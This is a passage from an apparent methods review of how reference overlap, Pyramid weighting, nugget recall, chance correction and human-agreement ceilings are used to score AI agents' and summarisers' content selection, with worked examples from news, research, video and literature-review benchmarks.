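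Two-step mode raised precision, which Chien and colleagues describe as closer alignment with the journalists, but it did not reliably improve win rates and lowered them for GPT-4o and Gemma 3. They take this as a further sign that closer alignment does not ensure higher quality. However, two-step mode was not closer to the journalists overall. GPT-4o's search precision rose from 0.327 to 0.635, but its recall fell from 0.292 to 0.095 and its F1 from 0.233 to 0.150. F1 and win rates both fell for GPT-4o and Gemma 3, as one would expect if F1 tracked quality. The change of mode shows that precision alone is a poor guide to quality, which even supporters of overlap can accept.

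The editing scores give reason to doubt that the agents were choosing a different angle. In one-step mode, 81% of what GPT-4o inserted was also in the journalist's article. In two-step mode, the five models had editing precision between 0.84 and 0.94 but recall below 0.10. An agent that selects only one item from a reference of twelve has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.08 and an F1 of 0.15, which is close to the two-step pattern. Agents with these scores seem to have picked a few of the same facts as the journalist and stopped, rather than built a story from other facts. They could also have changed direction by removing items, but no agent removed anything.

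This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Qwen3-32B's articles included more historical context than the journalists'. If it inserted few items and most of them matched, much of the extra context must have come from somewhere else. It may have elaborated on the items it had, as it seems to have done with Maclean's reputation, or a minority of articles may have contained many unmatched items, which an average over articles can conceal. The number of matched and unmatched items in each article would show which happened. This matters because success with different facts would support the view that many selections are acceptable, whereas success from writing at length about a few of the journalist's facts would support the claim that selection matters less than presentation.

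The search tool may also contribute to low recall. If a useful fact is worded very differently from the query, its similarity can fall below 0.7, and then the agent never sees it. A journalist who remembers last season's transfer, or can call someone who does, doesn't have this limit. But the tool can't fully explain the low recall, because one-step agents used the same tool and had recalls of about 0.3. Two-step agents searched more often than one-step agents but found a smaller share of the reference, perhaps because many of their queries returned nothing.

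The rule-based baseline is a weak test of whether overlap predicts quality. Its F1 is far below that of any agent, so its articles should be the worst if overlap predicts quality even roughly. But the baseline also pastes in text without editing it, so a judge could reject its articles for their prose alone, and a poor result would not show that bad selection was the cause. A good result would cast doubt on the judge. A better baseline would choose facts at random and give them to the same model that writes the agents' articles.

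The most direct test would be to check, for each pair of agent articles on the same story, whether the one with the higher F1 also won on quality. Chien and colleagues already have the data for this, but they do not report how F1 correlates with quality for individual articles. With only a handful of systems, a counterexample such as Qwen3-32B shows that ranking systems by F1 can fail, but not how often it fails or whether F1 is useful for choosing between two drafts. The thousands of articles in NewsAgent would be more than enough for a reasonable estimate.

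The paper's overall verdict on the agents is also less favourable than their win rates suggest. Both versions of *NEWSAGENT* (Chien, 2025; Chien and colleagues, July 2026) conclude that agents struggle with "planning and narrative integration". If agents with these weaknesses still produce articles that compete well with professional journalism, either the weaknesses matter little to the finished article or the judge often fails to notice them.

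### A comparison with human readers

*Data Journalist Agent* (Lin, El and colleagues, 2026), a later study, avoids the main weakness of NewsAgent's evaluation by asking people which article they prefer. It describes Data2Story, a system that turns a dataset into an illustrated web article without being given an angle. Seven specialised agents divide the work, including one that gathers background, one that analyses the data and one that decides which findings to use. Lin and colleagues ran the system on 18 datasets for which people had already published articles, six each from *The Economist*, the visual-essay site The Pudding and the community data project TidyTuesday.

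To measure overlap, the researchers split each article into factual claims and used a language model to match claims that covered the same topic. The agent's articles covered 50.4% of the claims in the human articles, and 35.1% of the agent's claims had a counterpart in the human ones. These figures correspond to recall and precision and give an F1 of about 0.41. This is higher than any F1 in NewsAgent, but the standard for a match is far looser. Two claims about the same topic can match even if they make different points, whereas NewsAgent requires the same stored text.

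Fifty-three people recruited online each read one pair of articles without being told which one the agent wrote. Thirty-nine preferred the agent's article, 13 preferred the human one and one had no preference. They also rated the articles from 1 to 7 on five qualities. The agent's articles averaged 4.21 and the human ones 3.38. An article can therefore diverge from a professional's choices and still please its audience, and this result does not depend on an LLM judge.

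There is some evidence that coverage didn't determine which articles readers liked. The agent covered the most human claims on the *Economist* articles (73.0%), and readers rated its versions 1.02 points higher than the originals. It covered a smaller share on TidyTuesday and The Pudding, yet readers gave it its largest lead, 1.20 points, on TidyTuesday and rated it about level with The Pudding. These results are only suggestive because they come from three sources, with about 18 readers for each. The Pudding's teams also spend weeks designing each piece, which could explain the near tie better than any difference in claims.

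The main result also mixes the effects of selection and presentation. Data2Story attaches sources and lines of code to its claims so that readers can trace them. Its largest advantage was in transparency, at 1.49 points. When an AI judge rated the articles with this feature hidden, the agent's overall lead over the human articles fell from 1.23 points to 0.73. Readers may have rewarded the attached evidence more than the choice of claims.

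The agent's choices were not fully independent either. Fourteen of its 18 articles cited the human article that Lin and colleagues compared them with, and for the Pudding pieces, 44.3% of the agent's claims cited the human article. In those cases the human text was often the dataset itself. This probably raised the overlap, and it means that some of the agent articles readers preferred were partly based on the human articles they were compared with.

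Lin and colleagues also looked at what the agent had left out and found clear advantages in the human selections. A TidyTuesday article on repair cafés, where volunteers mend broken goods, used expert testimony to blame manufacturers for making products that independent mechanics can't easily diagnose or fix. The agent found in the data that repair cafés save knives far more often than printers, but didn't explain why. Lin and colleagues count such expert reporting among the things the agent couldn't replace with other material.

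The agent's chart for an *Economist* article about football managers left out something even more basic, the star players. The article's headline is that managers matter much less than most fans think, and the original chart supports this by placing managers and star players on the same scale. A star can add ten points to a team's season, while managers rarely add more than two. Many other facts in such an article could change without much harm, but the argument doesn't work without the players.

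## The view that only widely agreed content should count

Supporters of the third view think that some items belong in almost every competent version of a piece of work, while the rest depend on the author's taste. They therefore think an evaluator should weight each item by how many experts chose it, or by how much the finished work needs it. On this view, leaving the star players out of the football chart is the kind of omission that matters most.

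Suppose 95% of good writers and 50% of poor ones would include a certain fact. A poor writer is then ten times as likely as a good one to omit it, so its absence is strong evidence of poor work. Suppose 20% of good writers and 15% of poor ones would include another fact. Good and poor writers omit this one at similar rates (80% and 85%), so its absence is almost no evidence of poor work. Ordinary recall falls by the same amount whichever fact is missing.

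One of the two main scoring methods on this view counts content that most experts chose, and the other counts content that the work needs. Content can meet the second standard without meeting the first. *The Economist*'s article needed to mention the star players, but four other journalists with the same data might have written about something else and left them out.

### The Pyramid method

Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced the Pyramid method in 2004 to score summaries by how many human writers chose each fact. *The Pyramid Method*, by Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, starts from the observation that summaries with different content can be equally good, and uses the differences between writers to measure each fact's importance.

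Several people first summarise the same source independently. Annotators then group the phrases that express the same fact, even in different words, and each group becomes a content unit. A unit's weight is the number of people who included it. The units usually form a pyramid when arranged by weight, with a few at the top that everyone mentioned and many at the bottom that only one person mentioned.

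To score a new summary, an annotator adds up the weights of its units, giving zero to anything no author mentioned, and divides by the highest total that the same number of units could reach:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\sum_{u \in S} w(u)}{\max_{|S'| = |S|} \sum_{u \in S'} w(u)}$$

$S$ is the set of units in the new summary, $w(u)$ is the weight of unit $u$, and $S'$ is any selection with as many units as $S$.

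As an example, suppose four authors each summarise the news of a ferry accident in six units.

| Content unit | Authors who included it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry ran aground | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| Nobody died | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| The rudder had failed | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| The operator suspended the route | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| Helicopters lifted passengers off | 1, 4 | 2 |
| Eight minor details, two from each author | One author each | 1 each |

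Two agents write summaries of five units. Both report the grounding, the absence of deaths and the rudder. The first agent adds the two minor details that author 1 chose, and the second adds the two that author 2 chose. Each summary has a total weight of 4 + 4 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 13. The five highest-weighted units add up to 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 16, so both agents score 13/16 = 0.81, although they share no minor details. With author 1 as the only reference, their F1 scores would be 0.91 and 0.55. With author 2 as the only reference, the scores would be reversed.

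A third agent reports the grounding and four minor details. Its total is 8, for a score of 0.50. If an evaluator pooled the authors' units without weights, all three agents would have the same recall, 5 out of 13, so the evaluator needs the weights to see that the third agent missed the main story.

Weights from only four authors are rough. In the earlier example of an archive with 20 equally good facts, four journalists who each picked six at random would give about seven facts a weight of 2 or more by luck. Fewer than two facts, on average, would reach a weight of 3. Agreement between two of the four authors is therefore weak evidence that a fact is core content, and agreement among three or four is much better evidence.

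### Vital and optional nuggets

Nugget scoring relies on one assessor's judgment of what an answer needs, so it doesn't require several finished texts. TREC introduced it in 2003 for open-ended questions. In the procedure that *The Great Nugget Recall* adapts, the assessor lists possible nuggets and marks each one "vital" if every good answer must include it, or "okay" if it is useful but not essential. The assessor then checks which nuggets each system's answer contains.

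There are three common ways to turn these labels into a score. If the list has $V$ vital and $O$ okay nuggets, and an answer contains $v$ and $o$ of them, then

$$\text{Plain} = \frac{v+o}{V+O} \qquad \text{Vital-only} = \frac{v}{V} \qquad \text{Weighted} = \frac{v+0.5\,o}{V+0.5\,O}$$

One question in *The Great Nugget Recall* is how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. In a sample of five nuggets from a language model's list, four are vital, including that the rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans and that they waged wars to capture more. The okay nugget is that the trade increased slavery within Africa. One answer fully supports two of the vital nuggets but not the okay one. On this sample, its plain recall is 0.40, its vital-only recall is 0.50 and its weighted recall is 0.44.

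A single assessor may have unusual views about what is vital. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) recounts that Lin and Demner-Fushman proposed in 2006 to combine several assessors' labels into grades of importance, which applies the Pyramid method's weighting to nuggets. The combined grades might not match what any actual person wants from an answer. Dang and Lin (2007) tested this in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* and found that the combined scores correlate highly with scores from evaluations that model a real user.

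All three scores are forms of recall, so none of them falls when an agent adds padding. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) reports that longer answers generally contained more vital nuggets, and warns that the vital score needs balancing against length. But answers of the same length differed considerably in their number of vital nuggets, so the score does not just measure length.

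### Core references in DeepScholar-Bench

*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) applies this view to research agents. An agent receives the abstract of a recent paper and writes its related-work section, which explains how the paper relates to earlier research. The main test uses 63 computer science papers accepted at conferences. These papers' own related-work sections cite 23 works on average.

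A language model labels each of the human authors' references as important or unimportant. A reference is important if a good section must include it, and unimportant if the authors could have dropped it or replaced it with another source. An agent's reference coverage is the share of the important references that it also cites. A model also extracts nuggets from the human section and labels their importance, but the reported nugget coverage counts all nuggets equally, so only the reference score is limited to core content.

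These labels are a model's opinion of one team's list, so they don't show what several experts would agree on. Patel and colleagues compared them with people's judgments. In the first version of the study, people agreed with the model on 82% of references and 72% of nuggets. In a revised version, with 11 doctoral students as annotators, agreement was 83.3% for nuggets but only 65.9% for references. Each student picked at least six important and six unimportant references from a paper, so guessing would give about 50%. If the model errs equally in both directions, about a third of the references it calls important are ones people consider optional.

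Every system scored low on reference coverage. OpenAI's DeepResearch had the highest, citing 18.7% of the important references, and its sections contained 39.2% of the nuggets. A search agent using o3 reached 16.5% and 34.8%. Yet an LLM judge rated the sources DeepResearch cited as slightly more relevant on average than the human authors' own (0.629 against 0.585), so the system evidently found many suitable papers but few of those considered irreplaceable.

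A judge also compared the organisation of each agent's section with that of the human one. Across the nine existing systems in the study, reference coverage correlates at 0.83 with the share of comparisons that the agent won or tied. But the judge was told to ignore coverage and citations, so the choice of papers should not have affected its decision. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that core overlap predicts quality at the system level. More capable models probably both find more of the core papers and write better-organised sections.

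Patel and colleagues also ran an experiment that supports this explanation. They kept the language models in their own system fixed and changed only where its papers came from.

| Source of papers | Important references cited | Nuggets covered | Organisation: won or tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of arXiv, a preprint server | 0.167 | 0.370 | 0.786 |
| Parallel web search | 0.160 | 0.444 | 0.865 |
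| Tavily web search | 0.070 | 0.327 | 0.929 |
| The important references themselves | 1.000 | 0.528 | 0.778 |

Giving the system every important reference made almost no difference to organisation, and the search tool with the lowest reference coverage had the best result. (Reference coverage counts only arXiv links, so it may understate what the two web searches found.) Nugget coverage rose from 0.370 to 0.528, so having the core papers helps an agent report more of the facts in the human section. But the nuggets and the references come from the same human text, so the experiment shows only that one kind of overlap leads to another. It doesn't show whether a specialist would find the resulting section better.

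### Tests of weighted against plain recall

If optional items are mostly noise, removing them or giving them less weight should bring scores closer to human judgments. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* tests this fairly directly. It ranks search systems by the nuggets in the passages they retrieve and compares each ranking with the one based on human relevance labels. GPT-4o wrote the nuggets and decided which were vital. The figures are Kendall's tau for three years of TREC data.

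| Nuggets counted | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.769 |
| All, with okay nuggets at half weight | 0.860 | 0.829 | 0.760 |
| Vital only | 0.839 | 0.747 | 0.712 |

Plain recall did best every year, and vital-only recall did worst. When partial support earned no credit, plain recall still did best every year, but vital-only recall came last only in 2020 and 2021. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, fully automatic scores also agreed slightly less well with human-based scores when they counted only vital nuggets (a tau of 0.887 against 0.901 with one set of human-edited lists, and 0.727 against 0.758 with lists people wrote from scratch).

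One likely reason is that a shorter list gives a noisier score. An assessor's list in that study had about 14 nuggets, of which 8 or 9 were vital. If an answer has a one-half chance of containing each nugget, independently of the others, the standard deviation of its recall is about 13 percentage points with 14 nuggets and 17 points with 8 or 9. Optional nuggets give some information about how thorough an answer is, so discarding them does more harm than good unless the vital ones are much better evidence.

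The evidence for weighting is so far weaker than the argument for it, but these results don't refute the third view. The first test scores retrieved passages rather than finished reports, and it relies on a model's labels of what is vital. Labels from several experts might work better.

Scores that count every nugget predict individual preferences only modestly, so they are a weak baseline. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) scored pairs of answers to about 5,100 questions for which users had voted on the better answer. When a user picked a winner, the nugget score was higher for the same answer 54% of the time. In the remaining cases, it was higher for the other answer or the two were treated as tied. The researchers counted all nuggets because they found the strict vital score too harsh, particularly for questions with few nuggets.

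Disagreements were more common for ambiguous questions. When one user typed only "Potatoes", an answer about the history and nutritional value of potatoes got the higher nugget score, but the user preferred one about varieties and cooking. A request this vague may have no core content, because what an answer must include depends on what the person wants to know. Agreement was highest for questions that required a lot of knowledge, where experts presumably have a clearer idea of what belongs in an answer.

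### What several references cost

Finding out what most experts would include takes several experts per task, whereas a benchmark can copy a published reference list without new expert work. At TREC, an assessor took about 2.5 hours per topic to write a nugget list by hand, so four assessors on each of 100 topics would need about 1,000 hours before anyone scored an answer. Supporters can reply that researchers only have to make the lists once and can then reuse them for every new agent. Assessors also took only about an hour per topic when they edited a list that a language model had drafted.

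Another way to save time is to count how many existing documents mention a fact, instead of asking several people to choose which facts matter. *DoGMaTiQ* tried this on 59 report-writing systems. For each topic, it chose 20 nuggets from a large set of machine-written candidates, then compared the resulting ranking of systems with one based on human-written nuggets. Choosing the most frequently mentioned nuggets gave a tau of 0.541, worse than choosing at random (0.591). A classifier that weighed 19 criteria, such as clarity and relevance to the request, reached 0.734.

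This result doesn't count against the Pyramid method itself, in which people all summarise the same material for the same purpose. The writers of news stories in an archive were not answering the request, and they may all repeat background that nobody needs in the report. Counting how often the stories mention something is a poor substitute for several experts' choices, even though both seem to measure consensus.

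### When a model decides what is important

A language model can label thousands of items cheaply, but the score then partly measures agreement with that model's judgments. Models seem to label more facts as vital than people do. On the same 36 topics in *The Great Nugget Recall*, GPT-4o's lists contained about 12 vital nuggets each, while lists edited by human assessors contained about 9. An agent could therefore lose credit for omitting about three facts that only the model labeled vital.

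The problem is worse when the agent and the evaluator share a model. Ten of the systems in *DoGMaTiQ*'s test used Llama to generate their own nuggets while writing their reports. When the evaluation also used nuggets from Llama, these systems had in effect anticipated the nuggets they would be scored on. Their scores were inflated, and agreement with the human-nugget ranking fell from 0.734 to 0.319. The inflation did not appear when the evaluation used nuggets from Claude.

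Using a different family of models for evaluation is therefore sensible, though it can't remove preferences that the models share. Patel and colleagues repeated their scoring with three judges. For nugget coverage, Llama 4's scores did not correlate significantly with either of the other judges' scores, although a test on five systems could easily miss a real correlation. Checks against people are still necessary, but their results can vary considerably. Agreement on references fell from 82% in one check to 65.9% in another.

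### Original choices

Consensus weighting is least fair to an agent that finds something good no expert considered. In the ferry example, suppose an agent discovers that inspectors had warned about the rudder a month earlier. Many editors would lead with the warning, but it gets zero weight because none of the four authors knew about it.

How much the agent's score falls depends on what the discovery replaces. If it replaces one of the first agent's minor details, the total falls from 13 to 12 and the score from 0.81 to 0.75. If it replaces the news that nobody died, the score falls to 0.56. A supporter of the third view can defend this difference, since a report of a ferry accident should say whether anyone died, however good the rest of it is. With recall on vital nuggets, an agent that has room for both the vital nuggets and the discovery loses nothing by including the discovery, but gets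 no credit for it either. The score can therefore show that a report covers the essentials, but not that it is better than the usual one.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, build their benchmark from a tree of linked Wikipedia topics, without counting authors. Each link becomes a fact that a report might cover, which gives about 306 facts for each of 144 research requests. Breadth measures coverage of the tree's main branches, weighted equally. Depth measures how far a report follows chains of related facts, and gives more weight to the chains that the report develops best, so an agent can raise its depth score by pursuing subtopics of its own choice.

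Scoring depth and breadth separately makes it possible to distinguish models with similar overall coverage. GPT-5.6 Sol and one version of Qwen3.8 Max had nearly equal overall coverage, at 47.8% and 47.9%, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on depth (54.0% against 50.4%) and Qwen scored higher on breadth (46.6% against 43.1%). Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall coverage, at 57.0%.

But the tree replaces human consensus with other judgments. Claude Opus 4.8 selected the topics and wrote the requests and scoring criteria, so a preference shared by Claude models could have helped Claude Opus 5, although another company's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the scoring. The tree also limits credit to links between existing Wikipedia articles, so the inspectors' warning about the rudder would still receive no credit until someone had written about it on Wikipedia.

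## How far human experts agree with one another

A second journalist with the same assignment wouldn't get a perfect score of 1, so GPT-4o's search F1 of 0.23 in NewsAgent should be compared with how much journalists overlap with one another. If two journalists typically overlap by 0.25, the agent misses reference facts about as often as a colleague would, and an editor can't fault it for those omissions. If they typically overlap by 0.60, the agent is missing facts that most journalists would include. NewsAgent has only one journalist's article for each story, so there is no way to tell from its scores which is the case. It's also unclear how much of the 0.23 is due to chance.

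### Chance overlap

Suppose $N$ items are available, the reference contains $m$ of them, and an agent picks $k$ at random. Each pick has a probability of $m/N$ of being in the reference, so the expected number of matches is $km/N$. F1 is twice the number of matches divided by $k + m$, which is fixed, so

$$E[F_1] = \frac{2}{k+m} \times \frac{km}{N} = \frac{2km}{N(k+m)}$$

If an agent picks 20 of 100 items at random and the human list also has 20, it can expect four matches and an F1 of 0.20. Picking more items at random raises the expected F1, to 0.29 for 50 items and 0.33 for all 100. The chance level should therefore be based on the number of items the agent picked.

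It's often unclear what $N$ should be. If an agent and a human survey each cite 66 papers from a collection of a million, chance overlap is practically zero. But a simple keyword search might narrow the million papers to 500. If those 500 include all the survey's references, picking 66 of them at random could give an overlap of 0.13. Almost any agent looks skilful when $N$ is a million, so the smaller $N$ is the one to use when testing whether an agent adds anything to the search.

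Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) found in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* that people's habits also raise chance overlap. They used data from their company's highlighting service to compare the sentences that readers had marked for their own purposes in 120 web documents, taking 20% of a document's sentences from each reader. Two readers shared 29.2% of their sentences. Uniformly random choice would give 20%, but readers tend to mark sentences in similar places and of similar lengths. When the researchers randomly swapped each marked sentence for another of similar position and length, the expected overlap was 25.2%. In a typical document of 70 sentences, two readers who each mark 14 share about four, only 0.6 more than these habits alone would produce.

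That figure probably understates how much the readers agreed. Many had marked more than 20% of a document, and Nakayashiki and Watanabe discarded the extra marks at random because they couldn't tell which mattered most. Among pairs of readers who had marked little more than 20%, the overlap was 5.4 percentage points above chance, compared with 4.0 for all pairs.

### The human ceiling

How closely people agree depends on the task. *Rule Writing or Annotation*, an early study, reports that seven people who marked the simple noun phrases in 100 sentences had F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.93 against the standard annotations. Agreement is high on this task because grammar settles most cases. It is lower when people judge relevance or importance. In Voorhees's study, TREC's assessors would have scored an F1 of about 0.59 to 0.66 against each other, and two peer reviewers of the same manuscript seldom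 make the same criticism.

An evaluator can then place an agent between chance and the human ceiling:

$$\text{Relative score} = \frac{F_{\text{agent}} - F_{\text{chance}}}{F_{\text{human}} - F_{\text{chance}}}$$

The relative score is 0 at chance and 1 at the human ceiling. If chance is 0.20 and the ceiling is 0.50, an agent with an F1 of 0.44 has a relative score of 0.8. If the ceiling is 0.80, the same agent's relative score is 0.4. Cohen's kappa has the same form but uses perfect agreement instead of the human ceiling.

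The relative score is unreliable when people's agreement is barely above chance. Among Nakayashiki and Watanabe's readers, the gap between chance and the ceiling is four percentage points, so an error of two points in an agent's overlap would shift its relative score by 0.5. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends reporting confidence intervals, which would make this problem visible. It also discusses the effects of unbalanced labels, which matter here because people leave out most items. Two people who each pick 2 items out of 100 at random will agree on about 96% of them, almost entirely because both left them out. F1 avoids this inflation by ignoring items that neither person selected.

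Even a relative score of 1 doesn't show that an agent chose as well as a person. Experts also leave out items that other experts choose, so an agent's omissions may not be mistakes. But an expert's unmatched items might be sound alternatives, while the agent's might be irrelevant.

### How an agent can exceed the ceiling

An agent can exceed the human ceiling by matching experts' choices more closely than the experts match one another's. Suppose journalists covering a story include each of 4 core facts 80% of the time and each of 14 optional facts 20% of the time, choosing independently. They use six facts on average, and two journalists share about $4 \times 0.8^2 + 14 \times 0.2^2 = 3.1$, for an F1 of roughly 0.52. An agent that always picks the 4 core facts and any 2 optional ones can expect to share $4 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 0.2 = 3.6$ facts with a journalist, for an F1 of about 0.60.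 The agent scores higher because it makes the most common choices, while each journalist also follows personal preferences. A score above the ceiling could therefore mean that the agent is conventional rather than better than a journalist.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that a reader's choices overlapped more with the combined choices of other readers than with those of one other reader. On documents with at least three suitable readers, the overlap between two individuals was 3.6 percentage points above chance, and the overlap between one reader and the others combined was 5.0 points above chance. With six readers combined, it was 5.6 points above chance, though only 15 documents had enough readers for that test. None of the 22 language models in the study matched readers clearly better than another reader did.

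An agent can also exceed the level of agreement between experts by learning the habits of whoever made the reference. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports an example with models that classify recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. Earlier studies had put agreement between experts at 82% to 88%, but the models exceeded this range on the TUAB dataset. The paper suggests this was possible because one team had labelled TUAB, so a model could learn that team's judgments. On another dataset, where the researchers expected ordinary levels of disagreement, the models only approached the top of the human range. Similarly, an agent trained on one newspaper's archive might match its journalists' choices better than a reporter from another paper could, without choosing better facts.

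### Sentence selection in news articles

The best evidence on how instructions affect agreement comes from *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019). They asked five crowd workers to summarise each of 100 news articles and highlight the sentences they had used. In the open version, the workers covered whatever they thought was most important. In the guided version, their summaries had to answer three questions that other workers had written about the article. For an article about illuminated letters from Yankee Stadium that failed to sell at auction, one question was who owned the letters.

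The articles averaged 16.6 sentences. The table gives the average number of sentences per article that the workers agreed on.

| Workers who chose the sentence | Open task | Guided task |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 5.41 | 4.52 |
| At least 2 | 1.70 | 2.40 |
| At least 3 | 0.63 | 1.39 |
| At least 4 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| All 5 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

In the open task, all five workers agreed on only about three sentences across all 100 articles. The counts imply that each worker chose about 1.6 sentences per article in the open task, with an F1 between two workers of roughly 0.23. In the guided task, each chose about 1.9, with an F1 of roughly 0.45. Choosing sentences uniformly at random would give an F1 of 0.10 in the open task and 0.11 in the guided one. An agent with an F1 of 0.23 would be at the human ceiling on the open task, but only about a third of the way from chance to the ceiling on the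 guided one.

Some of the agreement on the open task comes from workers' tendency to choose sentences near the start of the article. In a separate exercise, Kryściński and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the sentences that workers considered important were in the first third of the article, about 25% in the second and 15% in the last. Two workers who followed this pattern but otherwise chose at random would have an F1 of about 0.13 instead of 0.10. Most of the gap between chance and the observed 0.23 remains, so the workers also agreed somewhat about content.

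In *ASPECTNEWS*, Ahuja, Xu and colleagues (2021) had five crowd workers read the first ten sentences of each article and select those relevant to an assigned topic. For articles about earthquakes, the topic was either the location or the recovery effort, and for articles about fraud, either the penalty or how the fraud worked. Of the sentences selected by at least one worker, only 7% were chosen by all five, while 20% were chosen by just one. These shares imply an F1 between two workers of about 0.54.

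That is higher than the 0.45 in Kryściński and colleagues' guided task, but the AspectNews workers also chose a larger share of the available sentences, so chance alone would give 0.27. After correcting for chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), the two guided tasks are almost equal, at 0.37 for AspectNews and 0.38 for Kryściński and colleagues. Their open task reaches only 0.15. AspectNews had no open version, so it can't show by itself that giving workers a focus raises agreement.

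Ahuja and colleagues also calculated the highest F1 that any selection could reach, given how much the workers disagreed. This maximum was between 0.60 and 0.70, depending on the topic. It is higher than the F1 between two workers because the best selection can follow the majority. On fraud penalties, the maximum was 0.60, their own system scored 0.45, and random choice would score about 0.29. The system was therefore roughly halfway between chance and the best possible score, although 0.45 on its own suggests that it got most things wrong.

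The summarisation systems in both studies are now out of date, but the agreement figures are less so because they depend on people and instructions. Later work has mainly changed who makes the choices and how researchers correct for chance. For example, Nakayashiki and Watanabe replaced paid crowd workers with people reading for their own purposes, and removed the effect of position before measuring agreement.

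### Random video summaries that matched people

Research on video summaries shows that F1 can be very misleading when nobody checks what score chance would produce. A summarisation system tries to pick the most important few seconds or minutes of a longer video. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Video Summaries*, Otani, Nakashima and colleagues (2019) tested the two most popular benchmarks for these systems by submitting summaries that ignored what was in the videos.

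The SumMe benchmark contains 25 personal videos. For each video, 15 to 18 people each made a summary no longer than 15% of the original. TVSum contains 50 YouTube videos, and people rated the importance of each two-second segment instead of making summaries. Evaluators then converted each person's ratings into a reference summary. On both benchmarks, F1 measures how many frames a system's summary shares with the human references.

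Most systems gave each frame an importance score, divided the video into segments, and averaged the frame scores within each segment. They then chose the set of segments with the highest total score that fitted within the length limit. Otani and colleagues replaced the importance scores with random numbers but still averaged the scores and chose segments in the same way. In some tests they kept the usual way of dividing the video, kernel temporal segmentation (KTS), which starts a new segment when the picture changes. In others they also drew the segment lengths at random, including a "two-peak" version that mixed segments of about 30 frames with segments of about 90.

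| | SumMe, average F1 over references | SumMe, F1 with closest reference | TVSum, average F1 over references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores, KTS segments | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Random scores, two-peak segments | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Published systems | 0.18–0.23 | 0.40–0.45 | 0.36–0.64 |
| People, scored against one another | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

On TVSum, random summaries scored slightly higher than human summaries and about the same as most leading systems. On SumMe, they matched several published systems but scored well below human summaries. Scoring each summary against only the closest human reference raised the random score on SumMe from 0.19 to 0.41 with KTS. The proposed Max-Recall metric, which scores an AI reviewer against its best-matching human reviewer, would raise chance overlap in the same way.

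Segment lengths explain most of the TVSum result. A segment's score is the average of its frames' scores, so a long segment scores no higher than a short one of the same quality but uses more of the length limit. For example, one 90-frame segment with an excellent score of 0.9 uses as much of the limit as three 30-frame segments that score only 0.4 each. The three short segments total 1.2, so the procedure selects them instead. It discards nearly all long segments, however important they are.

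This greatly shrinks the pool of frames that a summary is likely to draw from. If segments of 30 and 90 frames are equally common, the short ones make up a quarter of the video. Otani and colleagues put the share at roughly a third. The reference summaries on TVSum are made the same way, so they also consist mostly of short segments. If two random summaries each cover 15% of a video and draw from the same quarter of it, their expected F1 is 0.15/0.25 = 0.60, close to the 0.58 that Otani and colleagues measured. If they could draw from the whole video, the expected F1 would be only 0.15.

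On SumMe, people made the reference summaries directly, so the procedure did not remove long segments from them. But KTS produces long segments where little changes on screen. People tend to leave these out because they are dull, and the procedure leaves them out because they are long, so even random scores produce summaries that partly match the human ones.

The people who rated TVSum agreed about importance, but F1 scores didn't show this. When Otani and colleagues compared rankings of frames directly, without building summaries, Kendall's tau averaged 0.177 between people, compared with 0.042 and 0.020 for two published systems and zero for random scores. Adding up the frame scores in each segment, instead of averaging them, also made human summaries score clearly higher than random ones. Most researchers had averaged them, which gave much higher F1 scores on TVSum.

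Thirty crowd workers compared each pair of SumMe summaries on a scale from −2 to 2, and preferred the human summaries to the random ones by only 0.17 points on average. For most videos, each summary had some workers who strongly preferred it. Some wanted a summary to cover every event, while others wanted to see more of the main people or objects.

The systems that Otani and colleagues tested are now old, but the flaw was in the scoring procedure, which stayed in use. Two years after their study, *Video Summarization Using Deep Neural Networks* (Apostolidis, Adamantidou and colleagues, 2021) still described a 15% limit as typical and reported that most methods averaged scores within segments and chose segments in the same way.

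Agents that select text can have a similar problem. In NewsAgent, for example, an agent chooses only among the few items its searches return. If most of those items are in the journalist's article, even random choices among them will have high precision. A fair chance level would therefore come from random picks from the same search results, not from the whole database.

### Overlap between literature reviews

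Literature reviews are closer to agents' work, because reviewers search for their material as well as choosing it. Woodman, Thomas and Dickson (2012), in *How explicable are differences between reviews*, compared eight reviews published between 1998 and 2007 on community programmes to promote physical activity. They wanted to know whether health officials who relied on different reviews would see the same evidence.

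The reviews included 28 primary studies in total, and 22 (79%) appeared in only one review. Four studies appeared in two reviews, and two appeared in five. Two of the reviews included no studies because they accepted only controlled trials of programmes run through sporting organisations and found none. Each pair of the other six reviews shared about 1.6 studies on average, an F1 of roughly 0.25.

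How far an F1 of 0.25 exceeds chance depends on the pool of studies used for comparison. The reviewers chose from a literature far larger than these 28 studies, which are only the ones that at least one of them selected, and random picks from that literature would have an overlap close to zero. Random picks from the 28 alone would have an F1 of about 0.2, only slightly below that of the real reviews.

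Woodman and colleagues mostly attribute the low overlap to differences in scope rather than poor searching. For example, one review covered only young people, and another covered mass sporting events. The researchers could explain every omission from the three systematic reviews, which had explicit inclusion criteria, but not 12 omissions from a less systematic 1998 review. They couldn't tell whether reviewers had found and rejected a study or never found it, so some omissions consistent with a review's scope may still have been search failures.

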